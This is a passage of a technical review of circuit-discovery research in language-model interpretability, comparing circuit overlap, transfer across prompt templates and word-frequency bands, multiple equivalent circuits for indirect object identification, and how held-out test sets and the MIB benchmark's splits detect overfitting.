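The templates suggest a reason for such a sharp split. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb's form is the last word, so its number is available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry the number from "senators" across several words. A model could hardly use exactly the same edges for both. If this difference explains the two groups, they reflect the position of the noun that determines the verb rather than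 phrasing in general.

Wu and colleagues report the same dependence on templates for IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but the evidence for these tasks is weaker. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network, had an average error above 0.2. For greater-than, their appendix lists only one sentence, about something that lasted from one year to another, so any groups in that task probably reflect the digits in the year rather than the wording.

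### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". Researchers can test only some of the unlimited number of templates for a task, and the model may use a different circuit for an untested one. They also conclude that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal activations, may fail on a new template even if it works on the tested ones. Training models with sparse weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, did not remove the problem in their experiments.

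The argument holds only if new templates keep producing new circuits, since an unlimited number of templates could share a small number of circuits. Thirty agreement templates produced two main groups in GPT-2 small, and in Franco and colleagues' study, 30 combinations of wording and name order produced two groups for IOI. If hundreds of further templates fell into the same groups, two circuits, or one larger circuit containing both, would cover the task. Pythia's many wording groups are more worrying. Researchers could test whether new circuits keep appearing by adding templates and recording how often a new group appears.

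Wu and colleagues use two subject-verb agreement prompts from different templates to illustrate the risk for steering. They found a circuit for each prompt and ran it on the other prompt. The scores below are the probability of verbs with the correct grammatical number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong one.

| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
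|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard overlap of only 0.126. The circuit from the "teachers" prompt worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt. In the other direction, the circuit favoured the wrong verb, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the answer opposite to the intended direction. (Their text describes the intended verb as plural, although "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular one.)

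The circuit may not have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Everything outside the circuit carried activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also have scored below zero. The table omits the corrupted prompt's own score, so readers can't tell whether the circuit was harmful or had no effect. Steering would have failed either way, but a single pair of prompts doesn't show how often such failures occur.

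### Rewording that changes less

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that wording had much milder effects. They used a position-aware version of EAP to find circuits in models that rate text on a scale of 1 to 5. To check whether the circuits depended on the template, they traced them again on two kinds of paraphrase in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

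The milder paraphrase reworded only the instruction. For example, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The stronger one also renamed the labels in front of the text, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and "Premise:" to "Statement A:".

Rewording the instruction changed the circuit least when Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one statement follows from another. The circuits for the two wordings had a Jaccard overlap of 74.9%, with 200 edges per circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the original data overlapped by 65 to 70%, and random sets of edges overlapped by less than 5%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

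Their results for circuits of 100 edges allow a comparison across all six combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
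| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues treat the overlap between halves as a ceiling, but the overlap between the circuits for the original and reworded prompts exceeds it in two of the six rows. This can happen because the original and reworded prompts ask about the same sentences, while the two halves contain different sentences, and fewer of them. The real ceiling for a paraphrase is therefore probably higher. In the other four rows, the overlap after rewording is 8 to 18 percentage points below even the ceiling they used. The instruction's wording seems to have a modest effect on the circuit, and the 74.9% figure is the most favourable example.

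Renaming the labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 28 points and affected the circuit more than rewriting the whole question did. For sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between 50-edge circuits fell to 17.7%, below the 24 to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues give for circuits from different judging tasks. The models still used many of the same components. In 100-edge circuits, the overlap in heads and MLP blocks was 51 to 66%.

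The design may partly explain why the instruction's wording mattered little. Each corrupted prompt kept the instruction and changed the text to be judged, so edges that only process the instruction score close to zero however it is worded. But in the IOI and agreement templates, a new sentence structure can move the words that determine the answer.

Subject-verb agreement itself also offers a counterexample to Wu and colleagues. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), activations from one agreement circuit could control the verb across templates about as well as within a template. The circuit still worked after most alterations to one of the templates and with 36 new pairs of verbs, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Both findings can hold, because a circuit can be sufficient on many templates even if the highest-ranked edges differ from prompt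 to prompt.

The evidence is still divided when prompts vary much more than this. For example, a researcher can ask for an antonym with an instruction or with a few worked examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared these two styles using function vectors, which are activations that trigger a task when researchers insert them into another prompt. The vectors for the two styles came from sets of components that only partly overlapped.

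In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of component, attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads appeared in both prompt styles. The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of prompts. But they also transferred the heads' activations into prompts that lacked the task information, and activations from either style improved accuracy by a similar amount. Activations from a related task did not have the same effect. They attribute much of the difference between good and bad prompts to how strongly these shared heads respond, so a model can be sensitive to wording without switching circuits.

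### Instability as a property of the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) argues that differences between a model's circuits predict how well it performs. They should not do so if they were only an artefact of the discovery method. Sun treats a change of circuit within a task as a fact about the model and a sign that the model may generalise badly.

Sun defines a task as a probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs. A subtask is the part of that distribution in one cell of a partition, such as sums of two three-digit numbers. Each subtask has a "soft" circuit, which lists the average ablation effect of every edge, with none discarded.

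Stability is the average similarity between the soft circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks. If the task can be partitioned in several ways, Sun takes the lowest average. Similarity is the rank correlation between the two circuits' edge scores, which is 1 if all the edges have the same order in both.

Sun applied this definition to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with 64 subtasks that varied the length of each number from one to eight digits. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five families. Sums with the longer number first mostly belonged to a different family from sums with the longer number second, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. Accuracy also differed, at 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the order was reversed.

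In a second case, Sun tested Phi-1.5 on logical expressions that contained only "not", "True" and "False". Parentheses don't change the value of these expressions, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the right answer, so a good model should process them differently. A circuit's stability is therefore desirable only when the change to the prompt leaves the task the same.

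*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extends this work to changes of format. A model almost always failed on a sum written in words when it did not use its circuit for numerical sums, and it sometimes failed even when it did. This held for individual problems as well as for averages.

These results suggest that the discovery method doesn't explain all the differences, but they don't show that a change of circuit causes the errors. Longer numbers make addition harder, and they could separately change the edge scores. On some of Sun's subtasks the model was right less than 10% of the time, so there may have been no working mechanism to find. A circuit's stability also depends on the prompt. When Sun asked two larger models to reason step by step about sports questions, the models' circuits became more similar across random subsets of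 the questions.

GPT-2 small almost always chooses the right name for both name orders in IOI, which shows that a model can change circuits without losing accuracy. Sun would still count the duplication against the model, because a model with redundant mechanisms takes longer to describe and learning theory gives weaker guarantees for such models. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a more intelligent model would compress its separate procedures into one. These are reasons to prefer a model with a single circuit, but not to expect that existing models have one.

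### What counts as one task?

Researchers usually use their own judgement to decide which prompts belong to a task. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a collection of prompts that a person can solve with one algorithm. The three-step rule for IOI works with either name order, so ABBA and BABA prompts belong to the same task. If GPT-2 small uses different circuits for them, a circuit that covers only ABBA prompts is incomplete.

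Wu and colleagues' alternative is to define a task by its circuit. ABBA and BABA would then be two tasks, and a circuit for ABBA would be complete. This definition is useful in practice because it groups together the prompts on which a given intervention should work. But it also lets a researcher explain away any failed transfer by saying the new prompts were a different task.

The definition also requires choosing how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In Sun's addition study, a correlation threshold of 0.4 put all 64 subtasks into one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and as the threshold approached 1, each subtask became its own family. Most families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, so a small change in the threshold within that range could turn a few families into dozens.

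The answer also depends on the level of detail at which circuits are described. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recur reliably within a task but overlap heavily between tasks. Disabling one damages other tasks as much as its own. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur across its prompts. Grouping prompts by shared components would therefore merge tasks that people consider separate, while grouping them by shared neurons would split single tasks apart. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites an example of overlap between tasks in GPT-2 Medium, where the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important heads.

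A circuit-based definition thus still depends on human choices about thresholds and level of detail. Researchers could make those choices less arbitrary by testing predictions based on the resulting groups. If prompts in a group share a circuit in any useful sense, a circuit found on some of them should remain faithful on new templates assigned to that group, and an intervention that works on some of the prompts should work on the rest.

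## Can circuits that look different be doing the same computation?

Circuits with different edges sometimes do the same computation, so a difference in edges alone doesn't justify grouping prompts by their circuits. A model may have several routes that carry the same information. A discovery method that has to return a small circuit keeps one route and drops the rest, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialisation for cases where circuits found under different conditions have different edges but work about equally well under all of those conditions. They found it when they varied only how common the words in the prompt were. A new template is a much bigger change, so their result is a reason to be careful when comparing edges, but it doesn't explain the template clusters that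 Franco and colleagues found.

### A copying task with rare and common words

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten filler words, and the same five words again. The model should output the target, because the target followed those five words the first time. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second set of five, so the model has nothing to match.

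Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They used four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew from all four in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with fresh words and prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. They chose ACDC over EAP-IG because, in all but the smallest model, EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy.

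The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from two runs on the same band and between circuits from different bands.

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

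In Pythia-1.4b, a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit share little more than a third of their edges, but two circuits for the same frequency band share hardly more. The low overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that the model copies rare words differently. The differences in the last column are statistically reliable, but nearly all of the disagreement between circuits is resampling variance.

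### Transfer efficiency

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges perform different computations. They started with a universal core of edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

- boost(b → b′) = accuracy of (core + edges specific to b) on band b′ − accuracy of the core alone on band b′
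- transfer efficiency(b) = average of boost(b → b′) over the other bands / boost(b → b)

An efficiency of 1 means that the added edges help other bands as much as their own. A value near 0 would indicate specialisation, and a negative value would mean that the edges hurt performance on other bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average boost was 0.756 on the edges' own band and 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97.0%. The lowest efficiency was 81.4%, in Pythia-70m, which does the task badly even without the added edges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

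The measure seems to include more edges than its definition covers. By definition, an edge is specific to a band if it appears in no other condition's circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing. But in every model, the own-band boosts equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so they probably come from adding every edge outside the core. Many of those edges also belong to other bands' circuits, so it would not be surprising if they helped on those bands too.

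The simpler comparison of complete circuits avoids this difficulty and supports the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was at most about three points in any model.

That small own-band advantage is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation pushes the three largest models close to chance, leaving little performance to compare. Under mean ablation the advantage is not significant, but in those three models it is larger in absolute terms, at 0.05 to 0.07. These results don't rule out a little real specialisation.

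### The shared core and the interchange tests

The universal core performs poorly by itself in the larger models. It recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Including edges found in at least three of the five conditions, rather than all five, closes at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. Redundant routes would produce this pattern. If each run selects a slightly different route, few edges appear in every run, but most of the useful ones appear in most runs.

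The core contains the standard copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. It includes all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer. Edges unique to one condition look much more like noise, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into another, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. It did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and the success rate for swaps between bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band.

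These figures, however, come from the layer at which the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the last token's activation holds the finished answer, and the model would output it however it was computed. The test shows that the bands store their answers in the same format, but it gives much less evidence about how the model computed them.

Word frequency does affect when the model's top prediction settles on the final answer. This happens about 78 to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61 to 72% for common ones. The extracted circuits show the same delay, which is compatible with a shared mechanism that needs more layers to reach a firm answer for rare words.

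### Would the tests notice two real mechanisms?

A negative result is informative only if the tests can also come out positive, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two different rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table of word pairs memorised in training.

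Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This showed that those six models had two mechanisms, so the researchers ran the same ACDC pipeline on them.

| | Same rule, new draw | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
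| Transfer | 0.999 (accuracy ratio) | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

The pipeline detected the difference in all six. This check is useful but easy, because one rule runs on attention and the other on MLP blocks. In a pretrained model, the circuits for two templates are more likely to share many heads and differ in some of the connections, and nobody has shown that the test would detect such a partial difference.

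A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%, and edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410m had an own-band advantage that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was 1.9 points.

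However, the replication is better evidence for noise than for phantom specialisation, because it found little apparent specialisation. Overlap between bands was about the same as overlap within them (0.54 versus 0.59 in Pythia-1.4b, and 0.69 versus 0.63 in Pythia-410m).

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How different two circuits appear also depends on what the test leaves switched on. When researchers run a circuit, each component v receives a sum over all earlier components u:

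input to v = Σ [ i(u,v) × current output of u + (1 − i(u,v)) × output of u on the corrupted prompt ]

Hanna and colleagues test circuits with edge-level evaluation, where i(u,v) is 1 only if the circuit contains the edge from u to v. In source-level evaluation, i(u,v) is 1 for every edge leaving u if the circuit contains at least one of them.

Suppose a toy network has an input, two heads (A and B), and an output, and the discovery method selects three of its five edges.

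| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| Input → B | No | Corrupted | Clean |
| A → B | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| A → output | No | Corrupted | Clean |
| B → output | Yes | Clean | Clean |

The input, A and B each have one selected edge, so the source-level test switches all five edges back on and runs the full model. If A's direct edge to the output contributes 3 to the logit difference and B's contributes 1, the circuit scores 1 out of 4 on the edge-level test and 4 out of 4 on the source-level test, even though it omits A's direct edge to the output, which is the most important edge.

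In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, the looser test raised the accuracy of the universal core, a deliberately incomplete circuit, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 in Pythia-1.4b, from about 12% to about 97%. The complete circuits in the four larger models already scored 88 to 96% at edge level, so they had little room to improve. Under a test that gives an incomplete circuit 97%, almost any circuit would transfer to almost any prompt. The test also gives the same score to two circuits that use the same components with different wiring.

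The looser test can give the lower score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher on the stricter, edge-level test. The looser test restores extra edges, which can carry signals that work against the correct answer and so lower the logit difference.

### How far this carries over to templates

Every copying prompt had the same layout, with the target in the same place and the same rule for finding it. A rare word doesn't require the model to compute the answer differently. A passive sentence or a new name order moves the words that determine the answer, which gives more reason to expect a different circuit. Phantom specialisation also requires circuits to transfer well, so it can't explain the pairs in Rai and colleagues' study in which both circuits failed on the other variant.

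Bayat Makou and colleagues made one change to the layout, removing the ten filler words. The new circuit they found in Pythia-160m had an overlap of 0.539 with the original.

| Circuit found on | Tested without filler | Tested with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without filler | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with filler | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They report a transfer of 96.7%, which matches the average of each circuit's accuracy on the other version divided by its accuracy on its own. Rai and colleagues instead compare each circuit with the home circuit, the one found on the prompts being tested. By that standard, the circuit found without filler scores 12 points lower than the home circuit on the longer prompts, while the circuit found with filler scores 6 points higher than the home circuit on the shorter ones. That looks like one-way transfer, the most common outcome among Rai and colleagues'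 136 pairs.

Transfer between frequency bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones, although the full model gets at least 92.9% on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which fits that explanation. Still, the common-word circuits fail on more than a quarter of rare-word prompts, and an average over all bands hides this.

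The transfer test would miss differences finer than an edge. ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without affecting transfer. A separate check found that the positions at which shared edges mattered differed slightly more between bands than between repeated draws. The test would also miss one head carrying different signals through the same edges, which Franco and colleagues reported for a name-mover head in ABBA and BABA prompts.

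### Several circuits for indirect object identification

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that do the same task but differ as much as possible. Their method learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. Each resulting circuit has to work with all edges outside it set to zero.

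For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, circuits from different random starting points had an overlap of 18.5%. The two circuits found with the penalty used many of the same heads and MLP blocks, with a component overlap of 64.2%, so they differ mainly in the edges between these components. On eight other datasets, the edge overlap was between 5 and 11%.

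Across 20 runs on IOI, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid realisations of the task and that none is *the* mechanism. This challenges the usual workflow, which returns a single circuit even if others would do as well.

Their follow-up suggests that the circuits differ less than the low overlap implies. With only the 11 common edges active, the model outputs the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it does so 86.7% of the time. An average circuit had about 930 edges, so the rest together add less than ten percentage points of accuracy. These other edges can vary from run to run with little effect, and the low overlap mostly reflects differences among them.

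The three-edge circuit also shows how easy an accuracy test can be to pass. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The circuit supplies the content the head copies but no input to steer its attention, so the head must attend equally to every token. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score probably falls further. This would give the right name most of the time without any of the heads that detect duplicates or suppress the subject in the full model.

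A stricter target leaves fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues also used edge pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. They regard the extra overlap as a by-product of preserving output unrelated to the task. But a circuit is supposed to explain the model, and some of these alternatives evidently pass only because the test doesn't cover most of what the model does.

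Pooling templates can also make an edge look necessary. Chen and colleagues found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on pooled IOI when they excluded the three edges from the search. They did find sparse, working circuits without those edges when they searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately. Even when the prompts stay the same, arbitrary choices in the method can change which circuit it finds. Across ACDC runs that visited the heads within a layer in different orders, 608 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 174 of those appeared in every circuit.

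### Why there can be so many

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a counting argument. Suppose the effects of edges simply add up. A circuit's effect on a set of prompts is then a list of D numbers, where D is the number of prompts times the number of outputs compared. If no edge contributes more than B to any of these numbers, and differences smaller than δ don't matter, the effects of circuits with s edges fall into at most K bins:

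K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more possible circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall in the same bin and so behave almost identically on every prompt. With enough circuits per bin, some pair will also have little overlap. This argument shows that the two circuits agree with each other, but their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption.

The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts, while the number of circuits stays fixed. The simplified graph in the proof would give GPT-2 small 156 edges, so at most 2^156 circuits. K is at least 2^D, so the guarantee fails once D reaches 156. If one number is compared on each prompt, that takes only 156 prompts. Many circuits may still fit a larger dataset, as the experiments suggest, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Each additional prompt may distinguish two circuits, provided it differs from the others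 in a relevant way.

More prompts can't always settle whether different circuits are doing the same computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each was consistent with about 536 different interpretations of what its neurons compute. These circuits weren't overfitting a sample of the task, because XOR has only four input combinations and they were correct on all of them. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

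Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable when the goal is to predict or control the model. If a researcher wants to know whether a circuit will work on a new template, any circuit that does is good enough. Uniqueness matters more for claims about how the model does the task, or whether it does two versions of the task in different ways.

### Circuits that look the same

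High overlap can mislead as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole components and then from individual neurons. They kept the top 10% of units on each prompt and defined the task's circuit as the units that recurred on at least half of the prompts. To see whether a circuit was specific to its task, they compared two losses of accuracy:

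specificity gap for task A = loss on A from disabling A's circuit − average loss on A from disabling the other tasks' circuits

| EAP-IG circuits made of | Share of each prompt's circuit that recurs (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The component circuits are stable but barely specific to their task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, which ranged from addition to school science questions. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Components that nearly every task needs will also recur across templates, so their recurrence is weak evidence that two templates share a mechanism.

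The choice of method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but for the same task, EAP-IG circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 with those found by relevance patching, another method of scoring components.

High overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. According to *PAHQ* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit discovery, Hanna and colleagues found circuits that shared 90% of their components with a reference circuit but had a faithfulness of 0% or 51%. Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit can fail because it lacks a single important one.

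### Reading overlap and transfer together

An overlap score means little unless it is compared with the overlap between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt and the overlap between unrelated tasks. A transfer test needs to compare the transferred circuit's score with that of the circuit originally found on those prompts, test individual edges, and be run in both directions. The four combinations of high or low overlap with good or poor transfer then support different conclusions.

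| Overlap | Transfer | What one can infer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Probably one mechanism, if the overlap clearly exceeds that between unrelated tasks | Two runs on the same rule in the two-rule models (overlap 0.79, transfer 0.999) |
| High | Low | The few edges that differ are important; the shared components may also carry different signals | No clear case for transfer; the nearest is the 90% match with 0% faithfulness that *PAHQ* reports |
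| Low | High | The difference in edges is not evidence of two mechanisms; the circuits may use interchangeable routes, or a small shared core may do most of the work | Frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b (overlap 0.37, accuracy 88% at home and 86% elsewhere) |
| Low | Low | Probably two mechanisms, if both circuits work at home and repeated runs on the same prompts do transfer | Different rules in the two-rule models (overlap 0.21, transfer efficiency −0.06) |

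## What does a held-out test set catch, and what does it miss?

A held-out test set can reveal overfitting only to what differs between it and the discovery set. If the test prompts reuse the discovery set's sentences with new names, a circuit that depends on those sentences will still pass. New sentences are a better test, but they leave other problems hidden. A circuit that combines two mechanisms can still score well, and the worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score.

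### Six kinds of test set

| Test set | What is new in it | Overfitting it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | Nothing | None |
| Random split | Combinations of names, places and objects | To the particular prompts drawn |
| New names and objects | The words that fill the slots | To particular words |
| Template-held-out split | The sentences | To the templates |
| Structural variant | The number of people, the position of the answer, or the like | A claim wider than the prompts support |
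| Adversarial search | The worst prompts in some large pool | Failures that an average hides |

A random split is a weaker test than it sounds. Wang and colleagues drew their names from a list of 100, so each name would appear in about 12 prompts in a discovery set of 600 prompts with two people each. Test prompts from the same generator would reuse those names and the same sentence templates in new combinations.

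The order in the table is approximate, because the designs change different things. An adversarial search can only find failures among the prompts in its pool. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for bad IOI prompts within a fixed sentence structure, so their search could find words that break the circuit but could not expose a dependence on that structure. A template-held-out split that reuses the old names can likewise miss a dependence on names.

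If a test set changes both names and templates, a drop in faithfulness doesn't reveal which change caused it. Testing every combination does, as in this invented example:

| | Old names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Old templates | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| New templates | 0.70 | 0.69 |

New templates cost this circuit about 0.2 and new names almost nothing, so it has overfitted the templates.

### What researchers hold out in practice

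Early work often had no way to test for template overfitting. Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs with ACDC used 50 prompts from one template, so no split of those prompts could test the circuit on an unseen template. Méloux and colleagues measured circuit error on the same prompts they used for discovery and described this as common practice.

Several recent papers use separate prompts for discovery and evaluation. Rai and colleagues used 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts for each task variant. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate sets of 100 prompts: one for discovery, one for comparing circuits, one for the final test, and one for computing the averages used in mean ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library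 for finding and testing circuits, and checks it on IOI with 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation.

As described, these splits separate prompts but not templates. They guard against overfitting to a small sample, which is a danger with 100 discovery prompts. Rai and colleagues go further by comparing variants, but that experiment is separate from the held-out test within each variant.

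### The benchmark's four splits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, has a stricter design. Each task has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning the method, a public test set for quick checks, and a private test set that only the organisers can see.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
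| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice quiz about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Mueller and colleagues describe the IOI data in two ways. The main text of their paper says that there are 40,000 prompts and that the private set has names and direct objects absent from the public training and test sets. The appendix describes a stricter separation, in which they divided the templates, names, places and objects into four disjoint groups and generated 10,000 prompts from each. The table of sizes lists only 1,000 prompts for each test set, and 22,000 in total.

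The difference matters because only the appendix describes a template-held-out split. If the appendix is right, validation and public test scores also come from new sentences, and each split has about 11 of the 43 templates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the report on a competition that used the benchmark, repeats the narrower description. Each IOI record lists its template, so researchers can check the three public sets. They can also use this field to score each template separately, since the leaderboard gives only one score per model and task.

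Some things stay the same in all four IOI splits. Every name is a single token in every model. The counterfactuals are built for prompts with two people, one of whom is named twice, so the test excludes three-person prompts. The circuit track also uses only one type of corrupted prompt, in which a new name replaces the second mention of the subject, so a circuit overfitted to that corruption would pass. Mueller and colleagues supply eight types of corrupted prompt for each IOI example, so a researcher could find a circuit with one type and test it with another.

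The test sets for the other tasks offer less protection against overfitting. Arithmetic has six templates, including one that gives prompts like "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", but Mueller and colleagues don't describe assigning different templates to different splits. The colour quiz has only 50 prompts in each test set, so a few unusual prompts could move the score.

### Why a leaderboard needs hidden prompts

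The benchmark has a public leaderboard, so people compete on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues expect researchers to use the public test set for fast prototyping, which gradually turns it into tuning data. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and each public score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best-scoring version will look almost 0.04 better than it is, even if nobody trained on the test prompts, because the team used those prompts to choose it.

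The private set prevents this because the organisers run the test. Entrants upload either circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or one set of edge scores from which the organisers construct the circuits. Entrants could eventually overfit to the private set too through repeated submissions, though much more slowly.

The gap between public and private scores would show how much this selection effect influenced the entries, but the competition's results tables give only private scores. Public scores could help explain one entry's results. It filtered out unstable edges and was among the best on most tasks, but on the colour quiz in Llama-3.1-8B its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The quiz has only 110 training prompts, so the method may have overfitted them, or it may suit the task badly. A good public score would favour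 overfitting to the public data, while a bad one would leave both explanations open.

### Choosing the circuit's size on the test set

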